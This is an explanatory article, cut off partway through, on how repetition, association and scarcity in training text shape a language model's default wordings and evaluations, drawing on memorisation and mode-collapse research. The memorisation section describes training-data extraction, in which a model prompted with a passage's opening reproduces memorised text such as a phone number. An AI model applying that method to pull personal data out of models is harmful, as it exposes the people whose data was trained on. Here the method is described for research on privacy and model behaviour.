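# How repetition, association and scarcity in training data shape a language model's default framings

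## What a default framing is and how training text could produce one

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every word that could come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a trained model given the phrase "so long and thanks for" assigns a high probability to "all" and a low one to "wasn't". Developers train the model on text, often trillions of words, mostly from the web. The trained model then generates all its text from these next-word probabilities, one word at a time.

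A model's default framing is the wording, association or evaluation it produces most often when the prompt does not ask for a particular one. An open question, such as why a strike happened or what to call the hero of a story, has many acceptable answers, but a trained model tends to give the same few. Some defaults are harmless matters of style. Others imply a view of who is to blame for something or what people should do about it, and a user who never sees the alternatives has little reason to suspect they exist.

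The training text is an obvious possible source of these habits. It may repeat a statement many times (repetition), often mention two things together (association), or contain very little written from any other point of view (scarcity). The evidence on how much these properties explain is mixed.

### Frames, wordings and verdicts

The idea of a frame comes from research on news and politics. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more noticeable in a text, so as to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral evaluation or a remedy. His example is American foreign news during the cold war, which singled out certain civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side. A frame does not have to do all four, and many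 sentences in a text do none of them.

Frames can change judgements without anyone stating a falsehood. Entman recounts an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Among subjects who read that a programme would save 200 people, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. That share was 22 percent among subjects who read that 400 people would die under the same programme.

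Entman held that texts make information salient by placing it prominently, repeating it, or associating it with familiar symbols, and that what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. Repetition, association and omission closely resemble the repetition, association and scarcity found in training text. But he was describing how texts affect human readers, so the resemblance is not evidence about how a neural network learns.

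A model can have a default phrasing, which is the wording it tends to use, and a default evaluation, which is the judgement it tends to express. Jurafsky and Martin give the sentence opening "The professor said that" as an example of where phrasing defaults can arise. A model trained on enough sentences in which the next word is "he" may come to supply "he" for professors in general. Evaluation is involved when a model answers questions about a rail strike by describing stranded commuters, which presents the strike as the problem when the model could have presented the pay offer that way. A model can have one kind of default without the other. It might open every answer about the strike with the same stock sentence but blame the union half the time and the employer half the time, or it might vary its wording and always blame the union.

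They also have to be measured differently. A computer can count a phrase in a corpus (a body of text) by searching for it, but finding an evaluation takes a human reader or a trained classifier. Entman complained that researchers too often counted positive and negative remarks as if they were all equally important, and so missed the frame most readers would pick up. Scoring a training corpus for sentiment towards a party or a country carries the same risk.

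### Why prediction favours the common continuation

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training the model sees a passage up to some point, gives a probability to every possible next token, and then receives a penalty that depends on the token that actually followed. The penalty, known as the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token:

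loss = −log q(next token | text so far)

The loss is near zero when the model gives the right token a probability near 1, and large when that probability is near 0. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to lower the average loss, and repeats this across the corpus.

Suppose that in some corpus the words "The strike was" lead into frame A ("disruptive") 80% of the time and into frame B ("justified") 20% of the time. A model that gives A the probability q has an average loss, using natural logarithms, of

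L(q) = −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

The loss is smallest where 0.8/q equals 0.2/(1 − q), which is at q = 0.8, and its value there is about 0.50. A model that splits its probability evenly has a loss of 0.69, while one that is overconfident in the majority frame, giving A a probability of 99%, has a higher loss of 0.93. The result holds for any number of continuations. Average cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the conditional frequencies in the text, meaning how often each continuation follows that particular context. The formula doesn't account for truth or fairness, so if 80% of the sentences are wrong, the best-fitting model is wrong 80% of the time.

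No real model matches the frequencies in its training text perfectly. Most long contexts occur only once, even in a vast corpus, so a model has no frequency to match and must extrapolate from similar contexts. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) surveyed more than 250 studies of models from before 2024 and concluded that many of the models' weaknesses look like learned text patterns applied too widely or too narrowly. Developers also filter out some sources and repeat others, so frequencies counted on the open web can differ from those in the text the model was trained on.

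### How decoding turns a majority into a near-monopoly

A list of probabilities is not yet an answer. Some procedure has to pick a token from the list, add it to the text and start again, and this step is called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. According to Jurafsky and Martin, developers seldom use it with large models, because the text comes out generic and repetitive. The usual alternative is to draw a token at random in proportion to its probability, with an adjustment called temperature. The network's raw scores, u, turn into probabilities through a function called the softmax, and the adjustment divides the scores by the temperature T beforehand, giving softmax(u/T). Since the scores are logarithms of the probabilities, up to a constant, this amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they again sum to one:

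p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At temperature 1, the perfectly fitted model of the strike still produces frame A 80% of the time, so the odds of A against B are 4 to 1. Sampling at temperature T raises those odds to the power 1/T. At 0.7 they become about 7.2 to 1, so A appears about 88% of the time. At 0.5 they become 16 to 1, so A appears about 94% of the time. Greedy decoding always produces A.

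A decoding setting, which doesn't change what the model learned, can nearly eliminate from the output a view that makes up a fifth of the corpus. Finding a framing in 80% of the text and 94% of the output therefore does not show that training exaggerated the skew. Measures of bias amplification (output more skewed than the data) mean little until researchers rule out decoding as the cause.

Temperature acts on individual tokens, not on whole frames. Suppose that frame A still has its 80%, but spread over eight different opening words with 10% each, while the whole 20% of frame B sits on one stock opening. Greedy decoding now picks frame B every time, and at temperature 0.5, A falls to about 67%. A minority view with a stock wording can therefore be chosen over a majority view that people express in many ways. Someone who counts the views in the corpus but not their wordings would not expect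 this.

### What happens after pretraining

The argument from cross-entropy applies most directly to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict general text. Modern models then go through several more stages. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes its models together with their training data, has documented the sequence in unusual detail. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ai2 pretrained its Olmo 3 models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

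Midtraining comes next. The model still learns to predict the next token, but on a smaller set of text that the developers chose to strengthen particular abilities. In Olmo 3, this set was 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining total. A shorter stage then trains the model to handle long documents. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining data. A "base model", meaning one that has had no post-training, may therefore already have been trained on a good deal of assistant-style text, and researchers who assume it simply reflects the web can draw the wrong conclusions.

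Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model learns to imitate example dialogues. The loss is again cross-entropy, so the model still learns to match frequencies, but now those of a much smaller set of examples. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, and trains the model to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a prediction of what people would prefer, or from an automatic check such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Neither DPO nor RL trains the model to match the frequencies of a text, which is one reason preference training can narrow the variety of a model's answers.

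One influential view is that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and learns mainly format and style in later stages. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested something close to this on six base models and their post-trained versions. In one task, the models judged whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity separated the two well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training made those answers worse on average. Post-training had the opposite effect on judgements about statements containing a negation. Several base models judged the truth of these statements badly even though the information was present in their internal activity, and post-training fixed the answers. In another experiment, adding 2,000 labelled examples to the fine-tuning data was enough to shift the direction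 of the authorship judgements.

These were judgements about a given text rather than answers to open questions, so they are only indirect evidence about default framings. But they do show that it is risky to compare a finished assistant with its pretraining corpus while ignoring the training stages in between. In the two models for which Laubrock had a saved copy from each stage, the drop in the authorship answers came during SFT. If defaults behave similarly, some may come from a few thousand example dialogues rather than from the trillions of tokens of pretraining text.

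### Measuring association

Raw counts cannot show that two words belong together, because common words turn up near everything. The standard remedy is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

Suppose that in a corpus of 1,000,000 sentences, "nurse" occurs in 1,000, "she" in 100,000, and both together in 400. If the words were independent, we would expect them to occur together in 0.001 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100 sentences. The actual number is four times that, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Each further bit would mean another doubling over chance. A PMI of zero means no association, and a negative PMI means the words occur together less often than expected by chance.

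Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, brought the measure into the study of large text collections. They counted how often one word followed another within a window of five words. In 15 million words of news agency text, "doctors" and "nurses" scored 10.7 bits. They warned that the score becomes unstable when counts are small, and ignored pairs seen five times or fewer. Two studies can also report different associations for the same pair of words in the same corpus if they use different windows, because a narrow window catches set phrases such as "bread and butter" while a wide one catches shared topics.

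A model's loss function also doesn't track PMI. Suppose "he" occurs in 300,000 sentences of the example corpus, 450 of which contain "nurse". Its PMI with "nurse" is only about 0.6 bits, far below the score for "she", yet "he" is the more common pronoun in sentences containing "nurse". A model that matches conditional frequencies would therefore produce "he" slightly more often in those sentences. A reported link between association and output can mean different things depending on whether the study used pair counts, conditional shares or PMI.

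### What each explanation predicts

If repetition drives defaults, a base model sampled at temperature 1 should produce a frame about as often as the frame appears in comparable passages of its training text. The model should produce the frame more often if copies are added to the corpus, and less often if they are removed. A default that is rare in the data would count against this, as would two frames that are about equally common in the data but have very different shares of the output. A correlation between a frame's frequency in the data and in the output is weak support, since whatever led people to write something often may also have led them to write it prominently, or in the sources that developers favour.

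The claim about association is narrower. The words that appear near a name or term in the training text should predict what the model says about it, even after accounting for how common each word is on its own. The most informative cases are those where co-occurrence and individual frequency predict different outputs, as with "he" and "she" above. Association explains little if the output follows a word's overall frequency regardless of its pairings, or if a skew remains after researchers have balanced the pairings in the training text.

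Scarcity depends on the absolute number of documents that present a frame, but it is easy to confuse with repetition because a frame that takes up 80% of the text leaves only 20% for the others. A split of 800,000 documents to 200,000 has the same ratio as eight to two, but it gives the model ample material to learn the minority view. With only ten documents, the model may learn neither view and draw on a neighbouring subject instead. The scarcity explanation therefore predicts that defaults are most rigid, and errors most frequent, on thinly covered subjects, and that adding a modest number of documents there should make a large difference. The explanation would be weaker if models readily produced views that appear in hardly any documents, or kept to one view where the alternatives are plentiful.

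Absences in a corpus used to be hard to measure. Church and Hanks pointed out that two words which each occur ten times per million words should appear together by chance only once in ten billion, too rarely for anyone to notice a shortfall in the corpora of their day. In a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, the same pair should appear together about 590 times, so a count of zero would now be striking. But this works only for terms the researcher thinks to look up, and a view that nobody wrote down leaves no string to search for.

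### Why open corpora matter

All of these tests need one count from the model's output and another from its training text. Anyone with access to a model can get the output, but the training text is harder to get. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosing how pretraining was done. Of the 27 "open-weight" releases, which offered the trained parameters but little else, none disclosed enough for outsiders to reproduce the data, and none met the criterion for describing the data's composition by domain. All 14 fully open releases met the criterion on reproducing the data, which is expected given how the two groups were defined. Disclosure also doesn't reliably improve with time. Meta's first Llama report listed its data sources and the proportion drawn from each, but later Llama reports have no equivalent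 breakdown.

Research on defaults therefore relies on a few open corpora and the models trained on them. The Pythia models, released in 2023, were trained on the Pile, a corpus from 2020. They come with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Ai2 has released the Dolma corpus and the OLMo series of models. Search tools such as infini-gram can count how often any sequence of words occurs in such a corpus. A researcher can use the corpus, checkpoints and search tool together to check whether a phrase was common in the text and when the model began to produce it.

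Researchers now have more open material for tracing a model's habits to its training. Olmo 3's training corpus is openly licensed, and *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of models trained on it, includes the order of the training data, so anyone can regenerate the text used at a given training step. The fully open model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) comes with checkpoints from pretraining through SFT, DPO and RL, so researchers can see at which stage a habit first appears. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) also releases the preference data used in post-training. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* reports that the team traced a model's skill at social reasoning to its training text and found that writing rich in dialogue between people had an outsized influence.

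However, most people don't use these models. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* notes that the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Olmicro, released in November 2026 with its training data and 1,707 checkpoints, is meant to give researchers a more modern equivalent, though its five models are also small. Outsiders can't see the training text of the leading commercial assistants and can only assume that it resembles the open kind.

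### How far simple statistics go

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) ran the broadest test of a frequency account in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They trained 18 small models, six for each of three network designs, and saved 73 checkpoints of each, 1,314 in all. Existing models, including Pythia, brought the total to 1,418 model instances. They tested the models on a large set of words in ordinary English sentences that did not occur in the training data, so no model could recite them.

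Researchers used a linear regression to predict the logarithm of the probability that a model gave each word. The regression used three quantities: the word's overall frequency, its five-gram probability (roughly how often it follows the four words before it), and how similar in meaning it is to the rest of its sentence. The first two are forms of repetition, and the third is loosely related to association. At their best, the three together explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in the log probabilities, depending on the model. After the first steps of training, they always explained at least half.

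The models also passed through the same phases. Early on, their predictions followed the frequency of individual words. The influence of frequency then fell and the influence of the longer word sequences rose, before both stabilised. Even late in training, the models gave common words more probability than the five-gram statistics warranted, which is a small but direct sign of a bias towards whatever is frequent.

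The 98% figure needs careful interpretation because the fit was best early in training, when word frequency mattered most and a model can do little else. The fit then declined, most of all in the largest Pythia models, just as these began to outperform the smaller ones on standard tests. Michaelov and colleagues infer that the larger models had started to use more complex cues. The largest had only 12 billion parameters, so extrapolating to today's leading systems is guesswork, but the trend suggests that simple counts would explain less of their behaviour.

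The regressions also worked about as well when the word counts came from a corpus other than the model's training data. They seem to rely mostly on the general statistics of English, which are much the same across corpora. A default evaluation of a politician or a strike would have to come from what distinguishes one corpus from another, and it appears over whole paragraphs, so a five-word window captures very little of it.

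## Repeated passages and stock sentence patterns

The clearest effect of repetition is memorisation, where a model can reproduce a training passage word for word when given its beginning. Researchers can measure this precisely by comparing the output with the original and counting how often the original occurs in the corpus. The connection between memorisation and default framings is less obvious, because people who ask open questions do not normally include the beginning of a training passage in their prompt.

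### Reciting a passage from its opening

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test that later studies have reused. The test splits a passage from the training text into an opening, p, of k tokens and a continuation, s. The continuation is extractable with k tokens of context if the model, prompted with p, produces exactly s under greedy decoding. For example, if the training text contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable with four words of context.

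Carlini and colleagues mainly tested the GPT-Neo family, four models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters, trained on the Pile. A random sample of the Pile would have included almost no heavily repeated text, so they drew 1,000 passages at each of many levels of repetition, from a couple of copies up to about 900. They repeated this for each passage length from 50 to 500 tokens in steps of 50, which produced roughly 500,000 passages. They then gave each model all but the last 50 tokens of a passage and tested whether it could reproduce those 50 tokens, about 25 words, exactly.

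The share of passages that the models could complete rose with the number of copies, the size of the model and the length of the prompt. All three relations were roughly log-linear. For copies, this means

share extractable ≈ a + b · log(number of copies)

so that going from 5 copies to 50 adds as many percentage points as going from 50 to 500. For model size, a tenfold increase added 19 points, which works out at nearly 6 points per doubling. The largest model completed 33% of the passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after a prompt of 450.

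These percentages are high because the sample contained a lot of repeated text. When Carlini and colleagues instead gave every passage in the Pile an equal chance of selection, they estimated that the largest model could reproduce at least 1% of the corpus.

A model can complete a passage correctly without having memorized it, since any competent model can continue "1, 2, 3, 4". To estimate how often this happens, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of the passages GPT-2 completed were number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. The rest of GPT-Neo's correct completions seem to come from memory of particular passages.

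### Less regular results elsewhere

The relation with model size held in other model families, but the relation with the number of copies was less consistent. Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis on T5, a family that learns by filling in deleted tokens. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters reproduced 3.5% of the sequences that occurred 100 times in its training text, compared with 53.6% for a GPT-Neo model of about the same size. T5 also reproduced sequences with 138 to 158 copies more often than those with 159 to 196. The sequences in the first group were mostly blank space, which is easy to predict however often it occurs.

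Deduplication, the removal of repeated text from a corpus before training, partly reduced how much training text models reproduced. Carlini and colleagues compared 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on C4, a corpus of web pages, with and without deduplication. The model trained on the original C4 reproduced 3.6% of the sequences that occurred fewer than 35 times in it, while a model trained on a version with every repeated 50-token string removed reproduced 1.2%. The benefit disappeared beyond about 100 copies, and sequences with at least 408 copies remained the easiest to extract. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the filter missed copies that differed slightly from one another.

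The OPT models were trained on deduplicated text that overlaps with the Pile. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. Without OPT's training text, Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether the cleaning worked very well or small changes in the data have large effects on what a model memorizes.

Most developers now deduplicate their corpora, so these early models probably recited more than a current model of the same size would. But deduplication only removes repeated text, so a cleaned corpus can still repeat the same view very often. If a thousand journalists each describe a strike as disruptive in their own words, a filter for identical passages leaves in all thousand articles.

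### Inserting the copies on purpose

Counting copies in an existing corpus can't separate the effect of repetition on recall from the effect of the text's simplicity, as the blank-space result illustrates. Text that occurs 500 times differs in kind from text that occurs twice. Much of it is software licences, legal notices and website menus, which may be easy to learn even without repetition.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by choosing the number of copies themselves. They trained models in pairs, a "standard" model on an ordinary English web corpus and a "perturbed" model on the same corpus, in nearly the same order, with extra documents inserted. The main set has eight models, one pair for each combination of model size (1 billion or 8 billion parameters) and amount of training data (100 billion or 500 billion tokens).

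The extra documents included passages from books and Wikipedia, invented biographies and questions from standard tests. For most kinds of document, Wei and colleagues randomly chose whether to insert each one 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Before inserting them, they searched the web corpus for existing copies and removed 7,540 matching pages so that the counts would be accurate. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

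Because the draw was random, the passages with 256 copies were on average no simpler than those with none. If the model recalls the repeated passages better, the copies must be the reason. The standard models provide a second check because they show how well a model predicts the same passages without training on them.

In one test, Wei and colleagues examined whether a model's loss can be used to identify which passages were in its training text. They used the largest perturbed model and passages from little-read books. The scores below are the probability that a passage with the given number of copies has a lower loss than a passage with none, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

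| Copies inserted | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 1.00 |

A single copy of a passage among 500 billion tokens left almost no trace on average, while 64 copies made the passage nearly unmistakable. Reciting a passage takes more copies than this kind of detection, so whether a model has "memorised" it depends partly on the test. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to lower the loss measurably. But when Wei and colleagues gave the model 50 tokens and asked for the next 100 exactly, a difference first appeared at 16 copies.

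Another of their experiments bears more directly on default phrasing. They took pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different wording, and inserted one of each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. With as few as four copies, the models favoured the inserted wording over its paraphrase more often than expected by chance, so repetition caused the preference. The test only compared the probabilities of two given sentences, so it does not show that a model would produce the favoured one unprompted.

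On nearly all the tests, recall rose more slowly with the number of copies in the models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and conclude that recall depends on how frequent a text is relative to the whole corpus. But the copies were also further apart in the longer training runs, which gave the models more time to forget between them, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Under either one, the number of copies is a poor predictor of recall unless the size of the corpus is known.

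Wei and colleagues also varied the timing of the copies, training six more 1-billion-parameter models that received them only in certain parts of the run. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model did not recall them, and checkpoints show that the memory faded once the copies stopped. When all the copies came in the last quarter, the model recalled more than a model that had received them throughout training.

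If wording preferences behave the same way, text from midtraining and fine-tuning, which come last, would affect them more than its volume suggests. A researcher who counts occurrences across a whole corpus without tracking their order would miss this. Hubble's experiments stop at pretraining, so they don't test it.

### How much a model can store

A model has room for only a small part of its training text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much by training small models on random sequences. Each sequence consisted of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits of information, so a sequence carries 704. Nothing in a random sequence helps to predict the rest of it, so a model can only do better than chance by storing the sequence itself. The amount stored is the information in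 the data minus what remains uncertain once the model is available:

bits memorised = H(data) − [−log₂ p(data | model)]

As Morris and colleagues added sequences, the total rose and then levelled off at a ceiling proportional to model size, about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 10 million parameters could therefore hold 36 million bits, or about 51,000 of these sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier estimated about 2 bits per parameter using a different method.

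At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, which take up about 7 terabytes, or about 2,000 times the model's capacity. Ordinary text compresses well, so the true gap is smaller, but still very large. The 3.6-bit figure comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, and applying it to one 400 times larger assumes that the ratio stays constant.

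The same researchers then trained models on ordinary web text with duplicates removed. While the data fitted within a model's capacity, the model mostly stored individual passages. Its loss on unseen text began to fall only when the data exceeded that capacity. One explanation they offer is that a full model can improve further only by sharing information between passages, which means learning patterns that apply to many of them. Large modern models train on far more text than they can store, so most of what they learn must be general patterns, including any tendency in how people write about a subject.

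Limited capacity also helps to explain why models retain repeated passages. Suppose a good general model of English needs 300 bits to encode a certain passage. Storing the passage uses up to 300 bits of capacity, however often it occurs. Predicting it correctly reduces the loss by about 300 bits each time it appears in training, so the total reduction is 256 times as large with 256 copies as with one. Training that lowers the average loss should therefore favour retaining such a passage over one that occurs once.

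Morris and colleagues also found that, with enough deduplicated training text, their models completed training passages in the extraction test about as often as passages outside the training data. The remaining successes were all due to general skill at prediction, as with GPT-2's number sequences. Completing a passage that occurred only once is therefore weak evidence that a model has memorized it.

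### When repetition affects other text

Repeating some documents can also change how well a model predicts other text. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on educational web pages. Repeated documents always made up 10% of the training tokens, but the size of the repeated pool varied, and with it the number of repetitions. In the largest model's standard run, the repeated share was about 690 million tokens, which could be 69 million tokens repeated ten times or 690,000 repeated a thousand times.

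The loss on unseen text rose and then fell as the pool shrank and the copies multiplied. The largest model did worst with about 155 copies of a 4.5-million-token pool, and the smallest with about 1,400 copies of a 50,000-token pool. At these peaks the loss was between 1.0% and 4.2% higher than without repetition. Loss falls so slowly with extra computation that even this small increase left the largest model no better than one trained without repetition on two-thirds of the computing budget.

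Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a simple linear regression with duplicated data points, which suggests that it isn't specific to language models. Documents repeated only a few times carry little extra weight. A tiny pool of documents repeated very many times takes little capacity to memorise, so the model can still learn normally from the rest of the data. Between these extremes, the pool carries a lot of weight but is too large to memorise with so little capacity, and fitting it distorts the model's other predictions.

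The most damaging number of copies fell almost in proportion as model size increased. The fitted formula gives about seven copies for a model with 8 billion parameters. That model is far larger than any the researchers trained, and they warn against using the formula to make exact predictions for very large models.

This is evidence that repetition has effects outside the repeated passages, as it must if it is to explain a model's defaults. But a higher loss shows only that predictions got worse, not how they changed. Chudnovsky and colleagues did not examine whether the models' writing had taken on the wording or opinions of the repeated documents. Their 10% dose is also very large, and at Hubble's 0.08%, Wei and colleagues saw no decline in general ability.

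### The same sentence with different words

A corpus can repeat a sentence's form with different words each time. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) defines a syntactic template as a sequence of parts of speech that recurs in a set of texts. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" both follow the sequence determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun. They share only the word "a", so a search for repeated wording would not connect them.

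Shaib and colleagues found templates by using software to label every word with its part of speech, then picking out the most common sequences of four to eight labels. They applied this method to 500 film review summaries written by OLMo-7B Instruct, an assistant model from Ai2. One template, which fits "creates a unique and intense viewing", appeared in 103 of the summaries.

To look for the source of the templates, the researchers labelled the parts of speech in a random sample of 10 billion tokens from Dolma, OLMo's pretraining corpus, and listed the sample's 50,000 most common sequences of six parts of speech. Of the templates in OLMo's output, 75% were on the list, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences that were not templates. The templates also ranked much higher, with a median rank of 337.5, compared with 9,651 for the other sequences (rank 1 is the most common). A template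 missing from the list could still occur in Dolma, but less often.

OLMo learned these patterns early. At the first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens, text that fitted the templates had an average perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text) of about 200, against about 500 for other text. The templates must therefore have come from pretraining, and the later stages that turned OLMo into an assistant did not remove them.

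These results fit the prediction that forms common in the training data become common in the output, but the test is easy to pass. Shaib and colleagues selected templates because they were frequent in OLMo's writing, and the most frequent sentence forms of any fluent writer of English would probably rank high in a large English corpus. The 36 labels they used allow more than two billion sequences of six, yet a third of the non-template sequences still appeared on a list of 50,000, which shows how heavily all English prose relies on a small stock of forms.

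Comparisons between models and people gave mixed results. Across the models that Shaib and colleagues tested on film reviews, about 95% of the summaries contained at least one six-part template, against 38% of the human-written texts. But longer texts are more likely to contain one. Per word, OLMo used about as many templates as the human summaries of film reviews (0.041 against 0.040). It used about twice as many as people did in news summaries and fewer than people did in medical reviews, which are formulaic even when people write them. Some other models exceeded the human rate by far more, such as Llama-3-70B with 0.151 on film reviews, but their developers have not released the training text.

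The share of film summaries containing a template stayed between about 96% and 98% whether Shaib and colleagues used greedy decoding or sampled at various temperatures from 0.8 upwards. Random sampling can swap one adjective for another without changing the structure of the sentence.

The same substitution appears when a model imperfectly reproduces a memorized passage. Shaib and colleagues gave OLMo the beginnings of frequently repeated passages and checked whether its continuations matched the originals word for word or only in their parts of speech. They found exact matches in 5.3% of cases and part-of-speech matches, including the exact ones, in 6.4%. In one case that matched only in parts of speech, the original described something as "shy, redundant" and OLMo wrote "timid, recursive". A search for copied strings would miss this sentence, even though it is plainly a copy.

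Templates are defaults of phrasing, and the same template can carry praise or criticism. For example, "creates a unique and intense viewing" and "offers a dull and predictable plot" share a form. Frequency in the corpus partly explains why a model favours that form, though it does not explain why models overuse some single words. It also does not explain why a summary praises the film.

### From recall to ordinary answers

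An extraction test prompts a model with the opening of a distinctive passage, which usually has only one continuation in the corpus. That continuation has a conditional frequency of 100% whether the passage occurs once or 256 times, so a model that matched conditional frequencies perfectly would recite it in either case. Extra copies help only because a real model needs repeated training to learn the passage and is more likely to use its limited capacity on text that recurs. An open question can be answered in many ways, so a stock answer's share of the replies in the corpus matters.

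In the Hubble insertions, a book passage of 1,000 characters, inserted 256 times, makes up less than a millionth of a corpus of 100 billion tokens. That is enough for a model to recite the passage when given its opening, but it gives no reason to expect the passage in an answer about literature.

Recall in Hubble also depended heavily on the prompt. The invented biographies listed facts such as a person's birthplace, university, email address and a long identification code. When a biography appeared 16 times in the training data, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could supply missing details with nearly 100% accuracy if the prompt included the biography up to that point. Accuracy dropped sharply when the prompt gave only the name. The models then wrote a generic statement instead of the identification code, because that continuation was more probable, although they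 had memorised the code and could produce it after the full text.

Changing the format of a question had a similar effect. Wei and colleagues inserted some questions from WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, into the training data in multiple-choice form. The more copies they inserted, the less accurate the models were when tested on the same questions as sentences to complete.

Wei and colleagues also trained models on many paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. At high levels of repetition, the larger of these models answered more accurately from the name alone than the model trained on identical copies. This suggests that a claim many people make in their own words may influence default framings more than a single text that many websites reprint. The evidence is limited because the experiment concerned facts about invented people, and paraphrasing MMLU questions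 did not help the models answer the originals.

*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence about everyday use. The researchers gave assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google 3,696 ordinary writing tasks, such as a travel post about Rwanda or a satire about bad coffee. The developers had not published their training text, so the researchers searched for matches in 10 terabytes of web pages collected up to March 2022. Depending on the model, 7% to 15% of the output was in strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared in those pages. When people wrote short stories or simple explanations for the same prompts, the typical text contained no such string.

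Long matches were much rarer. About 2.5% of the outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. The 50-token continuations that Carlini and colleagues required average 127 characters. Recitation that long is therefore uncommon in ordinary answers, although researchers can readily provoke it.

Some of the shorter matches were distinctive fragments that exist on only a handful of web pages, such as part of an explanation of how microwaves heat food. The rest were stock phrases like "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which a person could easily write without copying. Aerni and colleagues could not draw a clear line between the two kinds, and they did not count how often each string occurs online. Their results therefore show that assistants reuse existing wording more than people do, but not that they reuse the most repeated wording.

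They did find signs that training on a particular subject contributes. News articles about events from before a model's training cut-off contained almost twice as much matching text as articles about later events. The kind of writing mattered even more. Explanatory texts contained at least three times as much matching text as creative ones, and encyclopedia articles averaged over 27%. A request for a standard kind of text seems to narrow the range of likely continuations, a little like the opening of a passage does.

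Much of this reuse depends on the instructions. When Aerni and colleagues added a general instruction that discouraged copying existing text, the average share of matching text fell from about 16% to about 6% in Llama 3.1's answers and by at least 3 percentage points in those of the GPT and Claude models. The models could evidently reuse less text than they did by default. Even with the instruction, a few answers still contained copied strings of 600 to 700 characters.

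## The lighthouse keeper and "delve": defaults that are rare in the data

The sentence templates OLMo used most often were common in its pretraining text, as we would expect if repetition shaped its defaults. Some better-known habits of AI assistants are harder to trace to their training data. When a user asks for a story and gives no details, several current models tend to write about a lighthouse keeper, often called Elias. Earlier assistants became notorious for overusing "delve" and "intricate" in scientific prose, although these words are rare in the text that the models probably learned from.

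Researchers use the term "mode collapse" for this narrowing, in which a model concentrates its output on a few of the many answers it could give. Most attribute it to post-training, but they disagree about how post-training causes it and how much of the apparent sameness is real.

### Elias and the lighthouse

Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories for *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* from four models: Ai2's OLMo 7B Thinking, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave each model five bare prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each. They chose small models to save money, but observed that larger models from the same families write similar stories.

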